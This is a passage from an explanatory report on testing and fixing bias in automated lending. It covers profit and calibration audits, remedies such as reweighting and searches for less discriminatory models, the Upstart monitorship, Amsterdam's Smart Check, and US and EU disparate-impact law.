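Another test, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker, compares how profitable loans are across groups. A lender that sets a separate interest rate for each borrower can charge riskier people more, so in a competitive market it should expect the same return on every loan if it does not mind risk. If one group's loans are consistently more profitable, the lender has probably been charging that group too much for its risk.

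Suppose a lender wants an 8% return on one-year loans of £1,000, and anyone who defaults pays nothing back. It believes borrowers in group A have a 5% risk of default, so it charges them 13.7%. If their true risk is 7%, it will earn only about 5.7%. It believes borrowers in group B have a 10% risk, so it charges them 20%. If their true risk is 8%, it will earn 10.4%. Group B is riskier and should pay more than group A, but the gap between their rates should be smaller.

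This test largely avoids the problem with default rates, because groups with different risks should still produce the same return if the lender prices them correctly. It needs only the payments on each loan and the borrowers' groups. It can still mislead if the lender wants a higher return from riskier borrowers, or if one group is better at shopping around for cheap loans.

### An audit of 79,251 loans

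In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) used this test on a large American online lending platform whose software made every approval and pricing decision. They had payment records for 79,251 unsecured three-year personal loans from 2019, along with every input to the platform's risk model.

The platform could not ask borrowers about their race, so it used each person's surname and where they lived to estimate the probability that they belonged to a particular racial or ethnic group. It estimated gender from first names. Someone with a 70% chance of being Black would count as 0.7 of a Black borrower. The researchers got similar results when they assigned each person to the most likely group.

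They combined the payments from each group and calculated the annual return *r* that satisfies

amount lent = Σ (payment in year *t*) / (1 + *r*)^*t*

where *t* can be a fraction of a year, since borrowers paid monthly. The formula gives less weight to later payments because money received later is worth less to the lender.

| Borrowers | Average annual interest rate (APR) | Default rate | Lender's annual return |
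|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

(The returns for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers all fell between 8.3% and 8.8%.)

Black borrowers paid higher interest rates than White borrowers on average, but the difference was too small to make up for their higher rate of default. By the profit test, their loans were relatively cheap for the risk, even though comparing prices alone would suggest that the platform treated them worse. Women defaulted less often than men but paid almost the same rates, so by the same test their loans were relatively expensive.

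Coots and colleagues checked whether the platform's attitude to risk could explain these differences. The platform set a target return for each loan, which rose with the share of the loan it expected to lose:

expected loss = (1 / *P*₀) × Σ *f*(*t*) × (*P*ₜ − *R*ₜ)

Here *P*₀ is the original loan, *f*(*t*) is the probability of default in month *t*, *P*ₜ is the amount still owed and *R*ₜ is what the lender expects to recover. For example, suppose a borrower of £1,000 has a 5% chance of defaulting with £800 left to pay and a 5% chance of defaulting with £400 left. If the lender recovers nothing, its expected loss is £60, or 6% of the original loan.

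Black borrowers and men had some of the highest target returns, and the platform lost some of the largest shares of its money on them. If the platform had estimated risk correctly, it should have earned slightly more from them than from others. It earned less, so its attitude to risk cannot explain the gap.

The researchers also considered whether loans to Black borrowers and men were less profitable because these groups were more likely to turn down expensive offers. They used another dataset of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, in which only 14.7% of approved applicants accepted a loan, and estimated the returns if everyone approved had accepted the loan they first asked for. Loans to Black borrowers and men were still less profitable, which makes this explanation unlikely. However, the estimates assumed that the pattern among borrowers also held for people who never took a loan.

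### What calibration adds

A calibration test can show whether inaccurate risk estimates caused the difference in profits. The test requires both the lender's scores and repayment records, but the platform withheld its scores.

Coots and colleagues therefore trained their own model on the platform's inputs, without race or gender. It underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. It was well calibrated for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and for men. Adding race and gender corrected the errors, though American law does not allow lenders to use them this way. The AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a developer who looked only at the AUC would have missed the problem.

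The researchers' model may differ from the platform's, so they also compared borrowers who paid the same interest rate. The platform charged more for higher estimated risk, so borrowers on the same rate should have had similar risk scores. At any rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women slightly less often than men. This is evidence that the platform's own model made similar errors.

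The cause of these errors is harder to establish. A model that does not use race or gender can still make them if groups with the same recorded finances differ in risk. One possible reason for such a difference is that some borrowers have relatives or friends who can lend them money in an emergency, which a credit file does not show. The researchers could not test this explanation.

The audit also cannot show that the platform approved the right people. Suppose a lender rejects half of its good Black applicants at random and offers fair prices to the rest. The profit on its loans will look equal across racial groups. Black borrowers could therefore have received favourable prices from a lender that wrongly rejected other Black applicants. The estimates of race and gender add uncertainty because mistakes in assigning people to groups may hide part of a disparity, and the platform could not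 estimate race for 14.6% of borrowers or gender for 17%.

A well-calibrated score can still be unfair. The crude model that gave 100 people the same 70% chance of repaying was right on average, but it led the lender to reject good borrowers whom a better model would have identified. A lender could cause the same harm by ignoring information it already has about one group. An auditor can detect this by checking whether available information would improve predictions for some groups more than others.

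### When mortgage prices point the other way

*Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher mortgage rates than others with equivalent risk. The study estimated that this cost them more than $450 million a year across the United States. Online lenders had rate gaps similar to other lenders' on mortgages sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, but smaller gaps on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

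These results seem to conflict with the audit of personal loans, which Robert Bartlett also worked on. One reason they can both be right is that the lenders faced different risks. A lender usually bears the loss on an unsecured personal loan, but government-backed institutions take most of the risk on the mortgages studied here. Even if credit scores underestimate some borrowers' risk, a mortgage lender has little reason to charge them more for a loss that someone else will cover.

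Later mortgage data show smaller differences. Using loans from 2018 and 2019, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo found unexplained interest rate gaps of 0.01 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.02 points for Hispanic borrowers. On a $200,000 loan, this adds $1 or $2 to the monthly payment. Up-front fees were also $40 higher for Black borrowers and $80 higher for Hispanic borrowers. Borrowers can often pay more up front to get a lower rate, so comparing rates alone can be misleading.

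The FDIC economist's estimate was larger, at $1,583 more for Black borrowers than for similar White borrowers on a $200,000 conventional mortgage, and $542 more on a government-insured one. These figures don't show whether a different lender's model is fair. To test its own model, a bank would have to examine its approvals, prices and repayment records.

### Testing the target

Most of these tests assume that the recorded outcome is the right one to predict. A score can pass a calibration test by accurately predicting the wrong outcome, as the medical-cost algorithm did. An auditor can check for this by comparing the score with several plausible outcomes.

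In the earlier example of salaried and seasonal workers, the bank's scores matched the two-year label exactly, although both groups eventually repaid at the same rate. Comparing the scores with final repayment would reveal a problem that a test on the two-year label could not.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a formal test for models whose true target nobody can observe. A measure has discriminant validity if it does not capture something it is not supposed to measure. A depression questionnaire, for example, should not mainly detect anxiety. Coston's test checks whether a model predicts acceptable stand-ins for its target better than it predicts an impermissible outcome, such as race.

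The auditor first uses data kept separate from the test to convert the model's scores into a calibrated probability for each outcome, then calculates the penalty each person's prediction would receive for each outcome. If there is one acceptable outcome, the test checks whether its penalties are generally smaller than those for the impermissible one. If there are several, the auditor ranks the outcomes for each person from best to worst predicted. The model passes if the impermissible outcome tends to rank too low for chance to be a likely explanation.

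Coston tried this on a model that used law school applicants' test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall law school grades and passing the bar exam. The table shows how well the model's scores predicted each outcome.

| Outcome | AUC |
|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 |
| Overall grades | 0.65 |
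| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 |
| Race (White or non-White) | 0.89 |
| Gender | 0.50 |

The model passed the test for gender but failed it for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students. Coston also tried a version trained to hide information about race, but it failed too.

A failed test is inconclusive, because the model may predict the impermissible outcome better or the sample may be too small to show that it doesn't. Coston also tested COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS failed for both race and being under 25, though the result for race narrowly missed the required level of significance. Even if COMPAS had passed, re-arrest might still be a poor measure of crime.

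The law school result has another weakness, because 93% of the students in the data were White. After calibration, a score that contains no information would give every student a 93% chance of being White and a 50% chance of above-median first-year grades. Log loss, a common penalty for prediction errors, would be only 0.07 for race for each White student, but 0.69 for grades for every student. Race would look easier to predict than first-year grades for 93% of students, although the score is useless for both. The AUC of 0.89 is better evidence about the original model, because AUC does not depend on how common each outcome is. The version trained to hide race may have failed mainly because most students were White.

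In lending, the same effect could make the test too easy. Suppose 10% of borrowers default and 30% belong to a minority. A score with no information would have an average log loss of 0.33 for default and 0.61 for minority status, so with enough data it would pass. A score that predicted minority status much better than it predicted default could pass too. An auditor could avoid this by measuring how much the score improves on guessing the average rate for each outcome.

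## Changing the objective, the data or the model

An audit can show that a lender treats one group worse than others, but it may not show how to fix the problem. Each remedy addresses a particular fault, and a lender that chooses the wrong remedy may keep rejecting the same people.

| Fault | What can help | What won't |
|---|---|---|
| The label misrepresents one group | Another label, or a combination | More cases with the same label |
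| All errors count the same | Weighting errors by their cost | Raising average accuracy |
| The label records prejudiced decisions | Repayment as the label, or reweighting | Deleting only race or sex |
| Rejected applicants have no repayment record | Lending to some of them | Reweighting accepted people who don't resemble them |
| Staff lack time to check files | More review time, aimed at uncertain cases | A better credit model |

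### Combining labels

Changing the label alone removed most of the measured bias from the medical-cost algorithm. A lender may find this harder because the best label can take five years to become available, but it can combine an early label with data from older loans.

In the earlier example, 88 of 100 salaried borrowers and 88 of 100 seasonal workers eventually repaid, but the two-year label recorded 15 defaults in the first group and 25 in the second. Suppose older loans show that 20% of salaried borrowers who fall 90 days behind later repay in full, compared with 52% of seasonal workers. The bank can then count each recorded default as 0.2 of a repayment for a salaried borrower and 0.52 for a seasonal worker. This gives an estimate of 88 repayments in each group (85 + 15 × 0.2 for salaried borrowers and 75 + 25 × 0.52 for seasonal workers).

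Even a single catch-up rate of 40% for everyone would give 91% and 85%, so both groups would pass an 80% threshold. The method assumes that people still catch up as often as they used to. Combining labels that share a fault, such as 60 days late and 90 days late, would achieve little.

### Weighting errors and adding a constraint

If the label is sound but the objective treats all errors alike, the bank can minimise their total cost instead:

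*c*(R) × false rejections + *c*(A) × false approvals

If a false rejection costs the bank £1,000 and a false approval costs it £4,000, the best rule is to approve applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying. If the bank adds £1,000 to the cost of a false rejection for the applicant's own loss, the threshold falls to 4,000 / 6,000, or 67%. Someone with a 70% chance of repaying now gets a loan, on which the bank expects to lose £500. The bank, its other customers or a public guarantee has to cover that loss.

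Even the lower threshold wouldn't help group B's good borrowers in the short-file example, because the model's estimate for them was 46%.

A fairness constraint limits the gap between groups directly. Using the definitions in Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, the bank chooses the decision rule *h* that will

maximise TPR(*h*) − λ × FPR(*h*)

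subject to |SR(*h*, A) − SR(*h*, B)| ≤ ε

TPR is the share of good borrowers the rule approves, FPR is the share of eventual defaulters it approves, and SR is a group's approval rate. The bank chooses λ, the weight on false approvals, and ε, the largest gap it will allow. The bank can instead equalise false-rejection rates by replacing each group's SR in the second line with its TPR, which researchers call "equal opportunity".

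A constraint on error rates relies on the label to identify errors, so if the label is biased, the constraint can rule out the fairer decision. The table compares two rules for the salaried and seasonal borrowers, assuming for simplicity that the bank can predict each outcome perfectly.

| | Approves everyone the label counts as good | Approves everyone who will eventually repay |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, salaried and seasonal | 85 and 75 | 88 and 88 |
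| False approvals according to the label | 0% and 0% | 3 of 15 (20%) and 13 of 25 (52%) |
| False rejections according to the label | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |
| People rejected who would repay in full | 3 and 13 | 0 and 0 |

A bank that required equal false-approval rates would accept the first rule and forbid the second, although the second makes no mistakes about final repayment. Requiring equal false-rejection rates would not rule out the first rule either. Requiring equal approval rates would, because approval rates don't depend on the label, but it would also forbid a gap between groups that really did repay at different rates.

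Fairness constraints on individual lenders can also fail to make the whole market fair. Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Fairness under Competition*, consider two lenders that each reject the same share of good borrowers in groups A and B, say 20%. For group A, the lenders use separate models whose errors are unrelated, so only 4% of good borrowers get no loan from either. For group B, they buy the same model from a third party, so they reject the same people, and 20% of good borrowers get no loan. In experiments on LendingClub data, making each lender's model fairer often made the combined result less fair.

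### Reweighting the data

If past decisions were prejudiced, a bank can give some training cases more weight and others less, so that the favourable label is equally common in both groups. A common formula is

weight = (share of cases in the group × share with the label) / share with both

The prejudiced loan officers in the earlier example approved 80% of group A and 40% of group B, or 60% overall. An approved applicant from group B would get a weight of (0.5 × 0.6) / 0.2 = 1.5, and a rejected one would get (0.5 × 0.4) / 0.3 = 0.67. With group A weighted the same way, the weighted approval rate in the training data would be 60% for both groups. Reweighting makes sense if the gap came from prejudice. If the labels recorded repayment correctly and the groups repaid at different rates, the weights would introduce an error.

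Alcarva tested reweighting on the Southern European lender's 20,000 applications. Reweighting raised the marginalised group's adverse impact ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 0.011. Before any correction, the ratio was 0.67 under the logistic regression and 0.58 under the neural network.

Alcarva also tried adversarial debiasing, in which a second model is trained to detect disparities in the first model's results and the first is trained to reduce them. This gave a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765, between the logistic regression's 0.734 and the original neural network's 0.792. The lender could therefore have had better predictions and a smaller gap than with its simplest model. The ratio alone doesn't show whether the extra approvals went to people who would repay.

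### Spending review time where it matters

A bank that lacks the time to review every loan application carefully has to decide which ones to review. Suppose a careful review would reveal whether an applicant will repay, and let *p* be the probability that they will. Without a review, the bank earns nothing if it rejects the applicant and expects to earn *p* × £1,000 − (1 − *p*) × £4,000 if it approves them. With a review, it approves only applicants who will repay, so it expects to earn *p* × £1,000. The table shows how much a review adds to the expected earnings from the better of the two choices available without one.

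| Estimated chance of repaying | Value of a perfect review |
|---|---|
| 20% | £200 |
| 50% | £500 |
| 80% | £800 |
| 95% | £200 |
| 99% | £40 |

The value of a review peaks at the approval threshold, so it makes sense to automate clear cases and send uncertain ones to staff. Real reviews are less reliable, so these figures are upper limits. They also hold only if the bank would otherwise make the better choice. If it automatically declines unverified applicants, reviewing one with a 90% chance of repaying is worth £900.

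Reviewers need enough time and the authority to overrule the computer, and the bank should measure mistakes as well as speed. It could fully review a random 100 of its 1,000 automatic refusals. If the reviewers reversed 15, the bank would estimate that about 150 of the 1,000 deserved approval. It could publish that estimate for each group beside the average processing time. A reversal is only an underwriter's opinion, but the bank could eventually check it by lending to those applicants and seeing whether they repay.

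### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A less discriminatory alternative is another model or rule that serves the same business need with a smaller gap between groups. Such models often exist because accuracy depends only on the number of mistakes, so equally accurate models can make different ones. For example, one model might rely on how long applicants have lived at their address and another on their savings. Each might misjudge 120 applicants in 1,000, but the first would reject more recent immigrants. Even the random numbers used in training can change who gets approved.

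A simple search takes advantage of this. Laufer and colleagues trained thousands of versions of the same kind of model, either on random resamples of the training data or with different random numbers. They sampled up to 100 of these models at a time, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on a second set of data, and measured its performance on a third set. They repeated the process 2,000 times. The table gives the average results for searches of 100 models that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year.

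| Model and method | Change in gap (percentage points) | Change in utility | Chose the model with the smallest final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled data | −4.5 | −0.011 | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampled data | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, resampled data | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, new random numbers | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |

Utility here is TPR − λ × FPR, as in the constrained formula. The random forest, a combination of many decision trees, became both fairer and more useful, though the gap shrank by only a point or less. On a smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, no search reduced it significantly. The search found the model with the smallest final gap in 0.4% to 1.8% of runs, about as often as choosing one of 100 models at random would. An honest search can therefore reject a model that later proves fairer, and Laufer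 and colleagues caution against punishing firms for this.

They also prove several results about what a search can achieve, including that past data alone cannot establish that a model is a valid alternative. If no two applicants are identical, someone can write a rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in the old data and everyone in the new data. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap in approval rates between groups on the new data, but no bank could use it. A court would have to judge whether a proposed model could reasonably be expected to work on future applicants.

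Another theorem gives the point at which a trade-off between utility and equal approval rates becomes unavoidable. Suppose group 1 has the higher repayment rate. A rule with no gap and at least the same utility exists whenever the current rule's utility is no more than

1 − min(*n*₁ / *n*₊, λ × *n*₂ / *n*₋) × (difference in repayment rates)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups, *n*₊ is the number of people who would repay and *n*₋ the number who wouldn't.

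In this report's first example, with 100 applicants in each group, a bank that knew who would repay would approve the 84 good borrowers in group A and the 72 in group B, and earn £156,000. Equalising approval rates would mean turning away 12 good borrowers in group A, which would reduce its profit to £144,000. The bank's actual rule earned £60,000, so a rule with no gap could in principle earn far more. But with the scores the bank had, equalising approval rates would have cost it £40,000. The theorem shows that unequal repayment rates don't always make a gap necessary, but it doesn't show that a lender has the information to close the gap.

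Laufer and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a fairer rule exists is NP-complete, even for a firm that knows the true probabilities, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their proof relates this to the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to an exact total. But such a firm can efficiently find a rule as close as it likes to the least discriminatory one, so computational difficulty is a poor excuse for missing a large improvement. The proof doesn't cover lenders that have to learn from a sample, though other researchers have developed search methods for several types of model.

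### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart is an American lending platform that uses machine learning and unconventional data, including borrowers' education, to assess personal loans. In 2020, two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that Upstart's use of education data could disadvantage people of colour. Upstart and the two groups appointed a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, to examine the model independently.

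Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admissions test scores to grouping them by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial minority had the same average as other colleges.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) found no evidence that individual inputs acted as close proxies for race or sex. But Black applicants' adverse impact ratio was below the monitor's 0.90 threshold for seeking alternative models, so the monitor tried many combinations of inputs and training settings. The table compares two of the resulting models with Upstart's own. Error is in points on a confidential scale that covers both default and early repayment.

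| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Black applicants' adverse impact ratio | Improved | At least 0.90 |
| Loans accepted by borrowers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The monitor favoured Model 2, which identified defaulters as well as Upstart's model did. Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor instead recommended using the method for future updates.

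Upstart and the monitor disagreed about how much accuracy a fairer model could lose. Upstart tested both models on the same sets of data and looked for a consistent difference. The monitor estimated how much the average error of Upstart's model might vary by chance and accepted any alternative whose average fell within one standard error, about 10 points.

Suppose the current model's errors on five sets of data are 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, and the alternative is 3 points worse on each. The alternative is clearly less accurate by Upstart's test but acceptable by the monitor's, because the 3-point difference is smaller than the standard error of about 3.5 points.

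The monitor had some evidence that such differences shrink in practice. In one test, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the period used for training but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. This evidence is weak because the test used a simplified version of Upstart's model, and the inputs were chosen partly using data from the later period.

Neither approach establishes how large a loss matters. With enough data, Upstart's approach could rule out a fairer model over a trivial difference. The monitor's approach allows a larger loss when the current model's performance is harder to measure, and its margin would shrink to about 5 points with 15 sets of data. A lender could instead decide in advance how much profit it would give up. The profit estimates in the table come closer to this, but they assume Upstart's predictions are correct, which puts any alternative at a disadvantage.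 The monitor also had no repayment records for the applicants Upstart had rejected.

Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger. But Upstart planned to use its new debiasing technique mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80, citing operational costs. The monitor warned that a lender will rarely adopt a fairer model if it insists on equal measured performance, however elaborate its testing. Upstart said its own approach could substantially reduce disparities, a claim the monitor did not verify.

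### Should a model use race or gender?

Stephanie Kelley and three colleagues used records from Home Credit, an international consumer lender, to test the effect of gender data. They simulated a lender under three kinds of law. Singapore lets lenders use gender in a model, the European Union lets them collect it but not use it in individual decisions, and the United States generally bans both collecting and using it. The business school INSEAD published a summary by one of the researchers.

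Removing gender from the model made discrimination nearly 2.8 times as large and cut profit by about 0.25%. In the summary's example of why this happens, women with three years' work experience repay as reliably as men with five. If most past borrowers were men, a model without gender sets the requirement for everyone near five years and rejects women who would have repaid. Rebalancing the training data by gender would lower the requirement, but the bank would then also approve some men who are poor risks.

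A lender could also infer gender from other inputs. In the study, this was up to 91% accurate, reduced discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%.

The discrimination measure compares how often approved men and approved women repay. It has the same weakness as comparing groups' default rates, so the 2.8 figure does not estimate how many more good female borrowers the lender would reject.

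Using a protected characteristic doesn't always help the disadvantaged group. In the audit of 79,251 personal loans, a model without race underestimated Black borrowers' risk, so adding race would have raised their estimated risk and probably their interest rates. People who support using group data to improve accuracy would have to accept this result or explain why accuracy should matter less here. The main objection to using protected characteristics is that two people with identical files would get different decisions because of their race or sex.

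A lender can avoid some of this conflict by using group data to choose between models but not to score applicants, as Laufer and colleagues did. Choosing a model still requires judging how much disparity to tolerate. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues that such judgements belong in public debate and that fairness measures should serve as warning signs, not constraints.

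### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to identify welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an unusually open attempt to repair a biased system. The city shared its code and ran the journalists' tests on its confidential data.

The model used 15 inputs, none of which stated gender or ethnicity. It learned from past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

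The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. In a trial that had no consequences for applicants, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of those without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

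The city then reweighted the training data. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among the other cases. On the trial data, this removed most of the gap between the two groups. But it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, and the city did not try to correct any disparities except those by nationality.

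From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened real applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The city had hoped for fewer investigations and a higher share that found a problem, but the number of investigations mostly rose and the share hardly changed. The city shelved the system in November 2023.

The threshold was probably too low. A score of 0.56 was enough to flag an application, but if half the training cases and only 7% of real ones deserve investigation, that score corresponds to a real probability of about 9%. A higher threshold would have reduced needless investigations, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction. The reweighting may have been too specific to the earlier data, and it did not make the label less subjective.

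The caseworkers were biased too. Before the pilot, they wrongly investigated women more often than men, and Dutch people more often than people without Dutch nationality. Smart Check replaced them completely during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

### The case against individual prediction

Some critics argue that certain decisions should not rest on a prediction about an individual at all. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, examine systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision on the result. They studied eight, including Upstart and the medical-cost algorithm, and looked for seven flaws in each:

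- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The label may not match the goal.
- The training data may not resemble the people the system will assess.
- Many events in people's lives are hard to predict.
- Groups may experience different errors that no algorithm can remove.
- People may be unable to challenge the result.
- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system, though most of the evidence for Upstart was indirect. They conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers should have to justify them before use. The published version, *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), puts this differently, arguing that the flaws cause these systems to "fail on [their] own terms".

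The first flaw is the most fundamental, because a perfect prediction would not fix it. A court that expects a defendant to miss a hearing could detain them or help them get there. Similarly, a bank that expects a seasonal worker to miss winter payments could refuse the loan or schedule larger payments in summer. The bank cannot tell which response is better from a model trained only to predict default under the usual terms.

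To challenge a decision, people need an explanation, access to their data and someone who can correct mistakes. Providing these costs money, so Wang and colleagues argue that proper appeals undermine the savings that made automation attractive. They found no satisfactory appeals process in any of the eight systems.

Defenders of prediction reply that human decisions have the same faults. A 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, cited by Narayanan, simulated the use of predictions to decide which defendants to jail before trial. The algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% compared with judges' decisions without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime, while reducing racial disparities. The British loan examiners and the recruiters discussed earlier also did worse than models in simulations.

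Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased, but they say a public body can use published rules instead of either judgement or machine learning. These rules are often crude, but people can understand and debate them, and simple formulas sometimes predict almost as well as machine learning. Narayanan adds that an agency might do more good by spending its modelling budget on helping more people than by selecting recipients more precisely.

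The reply is a strong argument against returning to unaided judgement, but it doesn't show that a particular system is good enough to use. Even if a tool predicts crime better than judges do, someone still has to decide how much risk justifies jailing a person. Narayanan describes a survey that asked people to choose between time in jail and being the victim of a crime. The researchers who ran it concluded that no existing tool could identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention.

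The case against prediction is weaker for loans than for jail or welfare. Wang and colleagues themselves apply a less demanding standard to private firms and to decisions where people can go elsewhere, though a rejected borrower has less choice if other lenders use the same model. An agency can usually decide welfare eligibility by checking present facts, such as income and household size, but a lender has to judge whether a borrower will repay, even if it uses a simple rule instead of a model.

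## What the law requires of automated lenders

The law determines who can demand that a bank justify its choice to predict default within two years instead of final repayment, and those rules changed in the United States in 2026. The table lists the main rules in the United States and the European Union.

| Rule | Who must explain what, and to whom | Does it reach the choice of target? |
|---|---|---|
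| US disparate impact (housing loans, and other credit in some states) | The lender must justify its practice to a court | Yes |
| US disparate treatment (all credit) | The lender must answer evidence of intentional discrimination in court | Only if it chose the target to favour or harm a group |
| US reasons for denial (all credit) | The lender must give the applicant its main reasons | No |
| EU equality law (race and sex) | The lender must justify its practice to a court | Yes |
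| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | The developer must document its design for regulators | Partly |
| EU data protection law | The lender or scoring company must explain the result to the applicant | Rarely |

### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

The doctrine of disparate impact comes from an employment case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than white applicants, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. The court ruled against the company without requiring proof that it meant to discriminate.

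American credit regulations adopted the same approach in 1977 and called it the "effects test". NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reproduces the wording that applied until July 2026. It leads to a three-step argument:

1. The applicant shows that a lending practice has a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group.
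2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the lender could reasonably meet that need as well with a less harmful practice.

Suppose the bank that rejected every seasonal worker because of its two-year default label has applicants from two groups, A and B, with different national origins. Seasonal workers make up 10% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B. The bank approves 90% of group A and 60% of group B, an adverse impact ratio of 0.67, which would support the first step.

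At the second step, the bank says that it needs to limit its losses and that its label helps to predict them. At the third, the applicants produce records of older loans showing that seasonal workers eventually repaid as often as salaried borrowers. A label that allowed for borrowers who catch up on late payments would therefore let the bank lend to seasonal workers at a profit. The bank might reply that late payments are expensive to chase, or that older loans are a poor guide to today's applicants. Either way, the court has to consider whether the two-year label is a good enough substitute for the bank's goal.

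A disparate treatment claim by the applicants would fail at an earlier stage, because nobody decided anything on the basis of national origin. The bank applied one rule to everyone and chose its label because the records were available.

In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill defended its employment tests by comparing workers' scores with their supervisors' ratings. The Supreme Court found this inadequate, partly because nobody could tell what standard the supervisors had used. In machine learning terms, the mill had shown that its tests predicted a label, the supervisors' ratings, and the Court questioned whether that label was sound.

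### The American rule of April 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) covers all consumer and business credit. It prohibits lenders from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or income from public assistance. The Act does not mention disparate impact, so the effects test appeared only in Regulation B, which implements the Act.

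The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), responsible for most of that regulation, removed the test on 22 April 2026. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), neutral practices are lawful unless they are proxies for protected characteristics and the lender designed or applied them intending to help or harm people on that basis. The agency received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. The rule took effect on 21 July.

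The CFPB bases its case mainly on the wording of ECOA. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. It relied heavily on that law's ban on acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because these words describe a result, whatever the motive. American employment law similarly covers acts that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker. ECOA only forbids lenders to "discriminate", which the agency reads as a ban on intentional discrimination.

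The Fair Housing Act's section on property loans is the hardest text for the CFPB to reconcile with its proposal. Like ECOA, it forbids discrimination without mentioning effects, yet the Supreme Court held that it allows disparate-impact claims. The advocacy group NCRC made this comparison in its comment on the proposal, and argued that ECOA's phrase "on the basis of" suggests effects more strongly than the Fair Housing Act's "because of".

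The CFPB replies that other parts of the housing law suggest it covers more than intentional discrimination. A neighbouring section does mention effects, and an exemption lets property appraisers consider factors other than race, sex and the other protected characteristics, which would be pointless if the law banned only intentional discrimination. ECOA's exemptions are different. One lets a lender use age in a statistically sound scoring system, which might otherwise be disparate treatment. The laws do differ here, but the Supreme Court said so little about the housing law's lending section that it is hard to know how much the difference would matter.

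Opponents also cite ECOA's punitive damages provision, which tells courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. They argue that this instruction would make no sense if every violation were intentional. The CFPB answers that there are degrees of intent, including reckless disregard for the law.

The Act's history supports the rule's opponents. In 1976, a Senate committee reported that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and named *Griggs* and *Albemarle* as guides. The CFPB accepts that this is evidence of what Congress wanted but considers it too weak to outweigh the text. Some supporters of the rule added that the report came two years after Congress wrote the original ban, but this objection is weakened by the fact that Congress re-enacted the whole Act in 1976.

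The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, though the Supreme Court later vacated one of those rulings on other grounds. Two more have assumed that it does without deciding.

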